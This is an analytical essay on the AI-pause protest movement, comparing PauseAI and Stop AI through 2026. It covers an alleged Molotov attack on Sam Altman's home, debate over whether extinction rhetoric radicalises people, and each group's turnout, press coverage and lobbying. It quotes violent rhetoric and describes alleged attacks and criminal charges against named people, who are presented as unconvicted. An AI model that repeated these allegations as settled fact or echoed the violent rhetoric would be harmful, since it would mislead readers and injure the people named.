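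Stop AI's statement ended by telling Kirchner that the group cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he hadn't "crossed a line you can't come back from". It then added, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the Forum found this highly inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared that he might attack them, and said his work on AI in any capacity had to end. Stop AI does not seem to have agreed. Gazetteer SF reported that Kaufmyn, appealing to him over the livestream in 2026, said they could "go forward in unity and fight this together". Her wording is understandable, since she was speaking to a missing friend, but OpenAI's staff would have had good reason to want a firmer answer about whether Stop AI would take him back.

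### Stop AI after its founders

Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had "always adhered to nonviolent activism" and that its current leadership was committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". The mention of statements probably referred to the founders. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, wrote in a September 2024 post, reproduced by Techdirt, that if people treated AGI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". The post is hard to reconcile with a record of nonviolence if that record includes what members say, though he did not ask anyone to shoot and nobody has accused him of violence.

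It is unclear whether Reichstadter still belongs to the group. According to both its April statement and Morgan's account, he left in 2025. But Stop AI's November 2025 press invitation listed him among the "Stop AI defendants", and Gazetteer SF described him as "currently affiliated with Stop AI" in its report from Kaufmyn's 2026 press conference, where he spoke.

He may have lost his membership but remained an ally, since he and Kaufmyn were defendants in the same case and still agreed about blocking doors. Stop AI's statement is the best evidence of who its members are, but the group issued it four days after the attack on Altman's home, when it had a strong motive to distance itself from a founder with such a quotation on record. If he keeps speaking at Stop AI's events, few outsiders will notice that he has left.

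### The attack on Altman's home

Daniel Moreno-Gama, who was 20, lived in Spring, Texas, near Houston. His lawyer describes him as a community college student who worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record. Prosecutors say he spent weeks planning to kill Altman, got a gun and ammunition, rented a car and drove to California.

At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, they allege, he threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of the driveway gate. Less than an hour later he was at OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, Rodriguez reported from the arraignment. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. He had a jug of kerosene and a lighter when police arrested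 him there. Nobody was hurt.

He was also carrying a document called "Your Last Warning", which prosecutors say argued against AI, called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. They say he admitted in it to trying to kill Altman, asked others to join him, and emailed a version to his former college the same day. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes the phrase "our impending extinction" from his writing.

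Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The U.S. attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. State prosecutors brought eight more charges, including two of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

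The defense and prosecution disagree about his state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters in April that he had a history of autism and mental illness and had acted in an acute crisis. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins replied that she saw no evidence of mental illness, only someone "who understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Ward later told the court that the defendant had sought treatment for psychosis and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that the defendant might be seriously ill but kept him in custody to protect the public. Weeks of planning don't rule out psychosis, so both sides may be partly right.

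The latest report on the state case dates from July. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that he had a diagnosis that made him eligible for diversion, which would replace prosecution with treatment, but his lawyers were not pursuing it for now. A judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. No report of its outcome has surfaced, and the charges remain allegations.

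### What the two groups knew about the suspect

Moreno-Gama had been in contact with both groups online. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI says that none of them explicitly called for violence, but that moderators found one ambiguous and gave him a warning. It also says he held no role in the group, joined no campaigns and attended no events.

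Goldman quotes a message of his from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On a server where people organise protests, a moderator could easily have read that as encouragement to come to a rally. It sounds sinister now because of what he allegedly did four months later. PauseAI has not identified the message that led to the warning.

Several months before the attack, Stop AI says, he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again. The rule kept such talk off the forum, but once he stopped posting, Stop AI had no way of knowing what he was thinking. Neither group is known to have reported him. They had little to report beyond a question and an ambiguous message, and the police had apparently done nothing after Stop AI's much more specific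 first call about Kirchner.

The known facts don't support calling Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", as some people online did. Anyone could join the server, including a journalist who only wanted to read it. His posts show that he was interested in PauseAI's cause and perhaps looking for company, but not that PauseAI recruited, trained or encouraged him.

The case is also poor evidence that illegal protest leads to violence. As far as anyone has reported, Moreno-Gama never took part in a blockade. He spent two years on the server of PauseAI, which forbids law-breaking, and apparently asked Stop AI a single question. The case is equally poor evidence that PauseAI is the dangerous group.

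### PauseAI's two statements

PauseAI US responded to the lockdown in November 2025 by condemning violence and threats "categorically" and calling Stop AI "a completely separate organization". It also described the precautions it takes at its own protests. Organisers consult the authorities and any security staff at the site. They check signs and reject any that could suggest violence even by accident, such as by showing blood, and they forbid figurative language that someone might take as a threat. One volunteer is responsible for keeping the sidewalk clear.

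The statement also says that PauseAI "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". The known facts support this. The only joint protest on record, which PauseAI US itself disclosed, took place in February 2024, before Stop AI existed. No evidence has emerged of a joint protest, shared funds or shared staff in the following 21 months.

The two groups still had some contacts in common. In December 2024 the podcaster John Sherman released a documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, which Techdirt says he produced with Stop AI. Goldman reports that Sherman interviews Holly Elmore in it and that she holds up a sign saying humanity can't survive AI smarter than people. A viewer could easily have taken Elmore and Stop AI for parts of one campaign, though giving an interview to a filmmaker who is also working with Stop AI isn't cooperation with Stop AI and doesn't make the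 statement false.

The statement is less complete about the time before the split. It mentions Kirchner's protest with PauseAI US but not that Reichstadter had led a team in the international network. Kirchner and others who went on to form Stop AI had met on PauseAI's Discord server, which Moreno-Gama later joined. Stop AI's founders had come out of PauseAI, though PauseAI US could accurately say that it had refused to let them break the law and had not worked with them since.

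PauseAI Global's statement of April 2026 gave more detail because the suspect had been on its own server. It disclosed that PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama after the attack and that a moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI usually does when it bans someone. PauseAI stopped the deletion once it realised that investigators might need the messages. Without that explanation, critics could have presented the missing messages as a cover-up. A few months earlier, after Kirchner disappeared, Sherman had invited the same suspicion by taking down the documentary and a podcast episode with Kirchner called "Go to Jail to Stop AI". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic and is one of the halt movement's most persistent critics, had kept copies of both.

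PauseAI's statement complained that critics were using "the actions of a lone individual" to discredit peaceful advocacy, but the word "lone" may have been premature. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. She may have had no part in the attack, and nobody has connected her to either group, but police were not yet sure that the suspect had acted alone.

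PauseAI also argued that peaceful movements prevent violence. If frightened people can't join one, it said, the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI similarly told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama's case doesn't support it, because he had found both groups and, according to prosecutors, attacked anyway. PauseAI could answer that he never became a real participant, and that a local group might have noticed he was unwell and talked him out of it. If so, a chat server open to everyone is a weak safeguard, and PauseAI would need to draw more of its silent members into groups where people know one another.

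Elmore also distinguished her branch, PauseAI US, from PauseAI Global. She told Goldman that the messages were on the global server, separate from her branch's organising channels, and that the suspect "didn't get any further in onboarding". She resented having to answer for him while preparing a lawful demonstration on Capitol Hill. Her distinction is accurate, but to follow it the public has to distinguish PauseAI US from PauseAI Global as well as from Stop AI.

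### How the press told the groups apart

Journalists sometimes made it harder for PauseAI to keep its distance. In its report on the lockdown, WIRED wrote that people affiliated with "Stop AI, No AGI, and Pause AI" had demonstrated outside AI companies, and in the next sentence that "protestors were arrested" for locking OpenAI's doors. Both sentences are true, but WIRED didn't say in that passage which group the arrested protesters belonged to. A reader unfamiliar with the groups could reasonably have thought that PauseAI locked doors too.

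The label "doomer", a mocking name for people who think AI may kill everyone, makes the groups even harder to tell apart. Fortune published Lozano and Oyekanmi's article under a headline that called Moreno-Gama a 20-year-old "AI doomer". The word also applies to Elmore, to many researchers at AI companies and to a member of Parliament who worries about extinction, so readers can learn from it what Moreno-Gama believed but not whether he belonged to a group.

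Goldman's article, also in Fortune, did much better. Its headline put both groups among those "facing questions after the attack", but she explained that they were separate, had split over civil disobedience, and both denied the suspect had ever been a member. After the lockdown, Transformer had published a guide to the protest groups that set out similar differences. Weiss-Blatt herself linked to it in a footnote to her Techdirt article, where she told readers not to confuse Stop AI with PauseAI or ControlAI.

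PauseAI's public efforts to distance itself therefore worked with people who read about the groups closely, even hostile readers. PauseAI still faced questions because the suspect had posted messages on its server, which no code of conduct for protests could have prevented. A law-abiding group can't rule out an attack by someone who shares its fears, even if it can prove that it didn't organise a blockade.

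### Whether talk of extinction radicalises people

Weiss-Blatt's main argument is that the danger comes from the message the groups share, that AI will soon kill everyone. People who believe it live under constant stress, she argues, and almost any act seems justified to them if it would save humanity. Some are young, anxious and looking for a purpose, and she argues that one of them may turn violent "even without explicit calls for violence". She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but is "raising the stakes about doom", and she makes the same complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky.

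She had warned about Stop AI long before the lockdown. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether the group was "creating the next Unabomber", a reference to Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs in a campaign against modern technology. Her evidence included Reichstadter's remark about bullets. She also quoted Kirchner saying he was willing to die for the cause and wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people". A year later, Kirchner's colleagues feared he might attack OpenAI's staff, which makes her warning look perceptive, although he is not known to have attacked anyone there.

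The two men's reported beliefs also fit her account. Kirchner was afraid for his sister, and Moreno-Gama wrote of impending extinction. But a great many people have heard the same message from authors, Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies, and very few have become violent. The message may still make a few vulnerable people more likely to become violent, but two cases are too few to tell by how much, particularly when one suspect's lawyers say he was psychotic and might have fixed on some other fear.

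Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people too easily conflate movements that want to destroy technology by force with those that want to regulate or pause it. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers who, as he tells it, turned to violence after nobody listened to their objections to new machines. He advises taking groups like PauseAI seriously because ignoring them feeds resentment, and he thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups.

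This only partly answers Weiss-Blatt, who objects to the groups' language more than to their existence. Lubrano's history also gives cause for concern. If movements turn violent when nobody listens, the next few years are dangerous for a movement that asks for a worldwide halt and is unlikely to get one soon. Kirchner reportedly lost faith in nonviolence because progress was too slow.

After the attack on Altman's home, Krueger published an essay calling it a "ridiculous double standard" to blame those who warn about AI for other people's violence. He argued that Americans don't usually hold a whole political movement responsible for an assassin and shouldn't start with this one. He also thought violence would be useless. He expected it to discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and turn AI into a national security matter, which would make public oversight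 and international agreement harder.

Krueger expects movements to turn violent mostly when the authorities use violence against them, and only rarely because of what they believe. He admits an exception in the bombings of abortion clinics by people who thought they were preventing the murder of unborn children. That case is uncomfortably close to AI, because the bombers also believed that the people inside a building were taking part in mass killing and that the law was protecting them. This belief was enough to lead a few opponents of abortion to violence, though most never hurt anyone.

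Krueger called the danger from AI "simply a fact, not a radical or violent ideology". One reader told him that his position was sound but badly defended, because people with dangerous ideologies also think their core beliefs are facts. The reader did not consider the movement dangerous but thought it should treat the attack as a warning.

Weiss-Blatt's critics could accept part of her argument without giving up their warnings. If it is true that AI might cause human extinction, people need to hear it, even if it frightens some of them. But accusing a company's staff of murder invites listeners to think about self-defence, because most people accept force against a murderer. Stop AI has often made that accusation. Its account described the blockades as an attempt to slow OpenAI down in its "attempted murder of everyone", and called Oliver Habryka, who runs the company behind LessWrong, a "pro-extinction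 murderer". A group could stop making such accusations and still publish all its forecasts and arguments. PauseAI US already forbids language that someone could take as a threat, but its rules do not stop Elmore from denouncing people who work at AI companies.

### From blocking doors to violence

Kirchner's story is the better evidence for a slide from civil disobedience to violence. He began with lawful protests, moved on to blockades when those seemed too weak, and then, if Hall is right, gave up on nonviolence when blockades seemed too weak as well. He also shared Stop AI's indifference to a criminal record, so the threat of punishment was less of a deterrent to him than to most people.

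But others in Stop AI took the same steps as Kirchner and went no further than blockades. Kaufmyn went to jail without hurting anyone, and Hall is the alleged victim. Early in 2025 Stop AI had four full-time members and about 15 volunteers, according to a Register report quoted by Techdirt. If one of those 19 people turned violent, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.1% to 26%, which is too wide to be useful. The calculation also assumes that Stop AI was picked at random from groups that block doors, but it has attracted this scrutiny largely because of Kirchner.

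Krueger points out that the environmental movement is far older and larger than the movement against AI, and that what people call ecoterrorism has mostly been arson and tree-spiking (driving metal into trunks to damage loggers' saws). This suggests that attacks aimed at people are rare even in a movement with a long tradition of law-breaking. The movement's history is less reassuring about attacks on property, since tree-spiking has injured people and a handful of such acts gave the whole movement a reputation for extremism.

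A weakness in Stop AI's reasoning could matter more than its tactics. Reichstadter defends trespassing as necessary to prevent human extinction, but that argument would also justify almost any other crime, including violent ones, so Stop AI needs a separate reason to go no further than blockades. It has a firm rule against violence, but its members often defended the rule by citing research by Erica Chenoweth, who concluded that peaceful movements win more often. Someone who accepts the rule for that reason may drop it after a year of blockades that change nothing, as Kirchner reportedly did. PauseAI gives the same practical reason but also says that violence would be wrong even if it worked, and a volunteer who believes that has no reason to reconsider when the campaign goes badly.

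## What each approach had produced by late 2026

By the end of 2026, PauseAI had many more supporters than Stop AI and far better access to politicians. Stop AI had received a lot of press coverage for a group of about 20. Neither group had slowed the AI companies. Other groups organised much of that year's protest against AI, and some of those had also begun to break the law.

### Turnout

PauseAI UK has the clearest record of growth. Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart held its first protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Miller told Foot (*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, 2026) that they were the only two there. Two years later, the group's largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026, about 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to Google DeepMind's and Meta's, which da Rui and Fournes call the largest AI safety protest up to then.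 On 21 November, according to Mills, about 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally for a moratorium on advanced AI.

PauseAI UK had estimated that attendance doubled about every seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would have become a little over 700 by late November, so the reported 1,000 at the rally was ahead of the trend. But Mills, who writes for a small news site, is the only source for that figure. PauseAI also organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harm AI already does. The two groups turned out in equal numbers, so PauseAI may have brought only about half the crowd.

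Stop AI hardly grew. Early in 2025 it had roughly 19 members and volunteers, and its blockade that February drew about 35 people. Gazetteer SF counted about 20 people at Wynd Kaufmyn's press conference before the trial, and about 20 with her outside City Hall in June 2026, when she announced her sentence. These two counts probably understate the group's support, because few people go to press conferences.

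### Members and money

PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups by mid-2026, and da Rui and Fournes report that around 200 people applied to volunteer every month. Applicants may not become active members, so the French chapter's count of more than a hundred paying members is a firmer number. The chapter also pays its own staff and had started ten local groups in about six months.

In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's essay, a founding director of PauseAI Australia guessed that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The chapter still tries to focus on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists. If the guess is right and applies elsewhere, PauseAI's growth partly reflects general anger at AI.

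Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September 2026. Signing up takes little effort. The turnout in November was equal to at most 5% of that number, assuming "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

Da Rui and Fournes said PauseAI Global needed $300,000 a year to survive and would run out of money in October 2026. PauseAI was still holding rallies in November, though it is unclear who paid for them. Stop AI's budget is unknown, so it is impossible to compare what each group achieved for the money it spent.

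### Press coverage

Stop AI does best on this measure. British, American and Israeli outlets covered Kaufmyn's jailing in August. Khan cites reports by the Guardian and AOL, and notes that supporters called Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". That is a lot of attention for one person's seven days in jail, given that PauseAI needed a march of 300 people to get coverage from the BBC and MIT Technology Review.

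News organisations also used pictures of the February march, with its placards demanding a pause, to illustrate general articles about public worry over AI. Da Rui and Fournes count this as a success because it connects the worry with PauseAI's demand. The pictures may help a little, but readers can easily miss a placard in a photograph.

The protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November allows a more direct comparison, because it included both lawful protesters and blockaders. The invitation, Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives*, asked people to demand that no AI stronger than today's be used to build its successor. It did not mention blocking doors. More than 100 people came, and police arrested four for blocking doors.

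Pho and Kennedy and Lara (2026), in *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, both put the arrests in their headlines, while Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) led with the protesters' fear. Two of the three headlines therefore gave four people in a doorway more prominence than a crowd at least 25 times as large. This supports Guido Reichstadter's belief that arrests bring attention. It also supports PauseAI's worry about them, since anyone who read only those two headlines would not have learned what the protesters wanted.

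Further into their coverage, Kennedy and Lara explained the demand and reported that one of the protesters was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". As a former insider, he would have been newsworthy even without an arrest.

### Access to legislators

PauseAI's lead over Stop AI is clearest in its contact with lawmakers. Eight members of the European Parliament came to its Brussels conference in February 2026, which had panellists from four political families. Its German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed the chapter's statement urging the government to support red lines for AI. In April, PauseAI US demonstrated at the Capitol and arranged for at least 60 people to meet congressional staff.

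It is hard to show that the meetings changed anything. No member of Congress is known to have endorsed a pause because of the April visits. The PauseAI Australia director, a maths teacher with no political connections, wrote that emailing and meeting politicians does shift their thinking, but "way too gradually!"

PauseAI's own accounts differ about its best result in Brussels. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, spoke at a conference there about the act's code of practice. Da Rui and Fournes say the conference led him to suggest adding conditional limits on developing AI beyond certain levels of capability. PauseAI UK recalled a milder and more ordinary regulatory proposal, that the code could cover how AI companies use their models internally. Only the first proposal would be a step towards a pause. In both accounts Benifei only made a suggestion, and he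 already favoured regulating AI.

Stop AI turned to legislators much later. In June 2026 Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its focus from AI companies to City Hall because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She said the shift had begun before the judge ordered her to keep away from OpenAI. She hoped to win over San Francisco's supervisors, especially Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors. She knew him from City College, where she had taught while he sat on the college's board.

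A city government can't impose a worldwide ban, and no supervisor is known to have taken up the cause. The change still matters to the dispute between the two groups because Kaufmyn had come to agree with PauseAI that government should be the main target. Not everyone in Stop AI's circle followed her. After police arrested Reichstadter and others at Anthropic in November, Stop AI members kept pacing outside with signs while police lined the entrance. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four arrested would get a ticket and a court date and then be released.

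PauseAI's better access to politicians came mostly from its lobbying, although staying legal probably made politicians more willing to meet the group. PauseAI has paid staff, chapters in many capitals and volunteers whose main task is to contact politicians, and Stop AI has had none of these. ControlAI also won the support of British politicians without holding protests.

### What companies and governments did

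No government had agreed to a pause or a ban by December 2026. Among companies, Google came closest to a concession when it gave British officials early access to Gemini 3 Pro after PauseAI UK's open letter, but it is uncertain whether the letter was the reason. Stop AI can't cite any change in how OpenAI builds AI.

Meanwhile the industry grew. Ban RSI reproduces revenue figures from Anthropic's IPO prospectus: $386 million in 2024, the year Stop AI first blocked OpenAI's doors, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Kennedy and Lara describe the IPO as the largest ever. If either campaign slowed Anthropic, the effect is too small to see in these figures.

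Anthropic also wrote in the prospectus that using AI to build better AI could be a considerable safety risk, and that it was considering changes to its safety policy to keep humans in control of the process. The November rally can't have prompted these statements, because the protesters quoted them in their invitation to it. The year's earlier protests might have contributed, as might the company's researchers, its lawyers or investor disclosure rules.

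### Marches that neither group led

Michaël Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, organised the march from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco on 21 March 2026. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) put the crowd at dozens, while Trazzi, quoted by Futurism, called it "the biggest AI safety protest in US history". Both may be right, since earlier American protests were tiny. Reichstadter took part, but it is unclear whether PauseAI US did so as an organisation.

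The second march, on 11 July, was bigger. A photograph by Hunter (2026) in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* shows protesters holding up a giant orange "PAUSE AI" sign below OpenAI's headquarters, so PauseAI's supporters were evidently there. It doesn't show whether PauseAI helped plan the march, and there is no firm evidence about Stop AI's part in it.

On 20 October, Irreplaceable, a coalition founded that August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, held Freeze AI Now, a walkout in 50 American cities. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside an OpenAI office in San Francisco, some with signs about data centres' use of water. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race, an AI safety group, spoke at that rally, as did Irreplaceable's Jeremy Ornstein. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI is known to have had a role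 in the walkout.

The two groups don't seem to have shared a platform at any of these events. PauseAI's supporters and Stop AI's best-known founder were willing to join Trazzi's marches, though not necessarily on the same day. A third organisation could bring in people from both sides without asking either to endorse the other's methods.

In London, PauseAI's coalition with Pull the Plug seems to have loosened by the end of the year. Two weeks after PauseAI's November rally, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* called for regulation and democratic oversight of AI and complained about surveillance, copyright and environmental damage. It did not mention extinction or a pause.

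### Arrests in Washington and New York

On 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, where OpenAI has a lobbying office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. At Stop AI's blockade in February 2025, three people were taken into custody. The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, a group opposed to AI, organised the August occupation. They described it as one of many actions across more than 20 states that month to make politicians "Dump Big Tech".

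Civil disobedience over AI had spread beyond Stop AI, though probably not because of it. Kaufmyn went to jail four days after the students' protest, so publicity about her jailing can't have inspired it. Climate activists had used sit-ins for years before they took up AI. The students' complaints also differed from Stop AI's. One organiser, Raya Gupta, spoke of jobs, clean drinking water and elections that "keep getting bought by Big Tech".

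The same pattern appeared in New York on the day of Anthropic's share sale. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least four protesters were arrested after rushing to block the front door of the Nasdaq building. The organisers feared that an AI crash would wipe out workers' pensions, and objected to the military's use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) lists nine groups, including Climate Defiance, the New York branch of Sunrise and the AIDS campaigners Act Up. Some protesters held "Freeze AI" signs.

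By late 2026, several large organisations with grievances other than extinction risk were also breaking the law at AI companies, which makes PauseAI's position harder. It can disown one small group that shares its fear of extinction, but few onlookers will keep track of which protesters belong to which organisation.

### Who can take credit

Worry about AI was rising for reasons largely unrelated to either group. Khan reports that by August 2026, more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers had called for international coordination to slow the most advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, arguing that recent incidents and the risk of biological misuse suggested AI had already crossed a safety threshold.

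PauseAI UK's surge in September shows the difficulty. It followed news of AI agents hacking companies, Coxon's resignation and an Anthropic researcher's warning, reported in IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. Miller gave Coxon much of the credit. He told Foot that PauseAI had grown steadily for three years, "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

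His candour fits PauseAI UK's own theory that people join mainly because of progress in AI. On that theory, the group's numbers would have risen even if its protests had persuaded nobody. September was also a small test of da Rui and Fournes's claim that an existing movement can use a sudden wave of concern, and PauseAI UK did fairly well. It had a name that people could find, held a protest outside Downing Street within days, and apparently filled a much larger rally two months later. But the concern didn't lead the British government to seek a pause, which the organisation was founded to achieve.

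Stop AI can similarly argue that its early arrests made protest at AI companies thinkable for the students in Washington or the crowds in San Francisco. Nobody can rule this out, but the known links to Stop AI are weak. Trazzi says a small PauseAI protest frustrated him into doing more, and Sunrise already had its own methods.

### Which comparisons are fair

Comparing each group with its own past is reasonably safe. PauseAI UK grew from two protesters to at least several hundred, while Stop AI stayed at about 20. Both groups operated amid the same news and rising public concern, so something else must explain why only PauseAI UK grew.

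Tactics are only one possible explanation for the groups' different results. London has an unusually large AI safety community, and PauseAI UK had paid staff. Stop AI's three founders were all gone or less visible, one of them after an alleged assault and a police search. A lawful group might also have shrunk after such a year.

Comparing protests within San Francisco is more useful because it rules out differences between cities. Trazzi's lawful march drew hundreds there in July 2026, about ten times the crowd at Kaufmyn's press conference a few weeks earlier. This suggests that Stop AI's small size wasn't due to a shortage of local people willing to protest. But a march and a press conference are different kinds of event, and the lawful walkout in October brought only about two dozen people to OpenAI, so being lawful isn't enough to draw a large crowd. David Krueger observed that almost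 everyone at the March protest knew someone else who was going, which may explain more of the difference than the risk of arrest does.

Press coverage is harder to compare because reporters presented Kaufmyn's jailing as the first of its kind, and later jailings won't be as novel. The number of meetings with legislators is a fair measure of access, but not of influence. There are almost no policy changes to compare.
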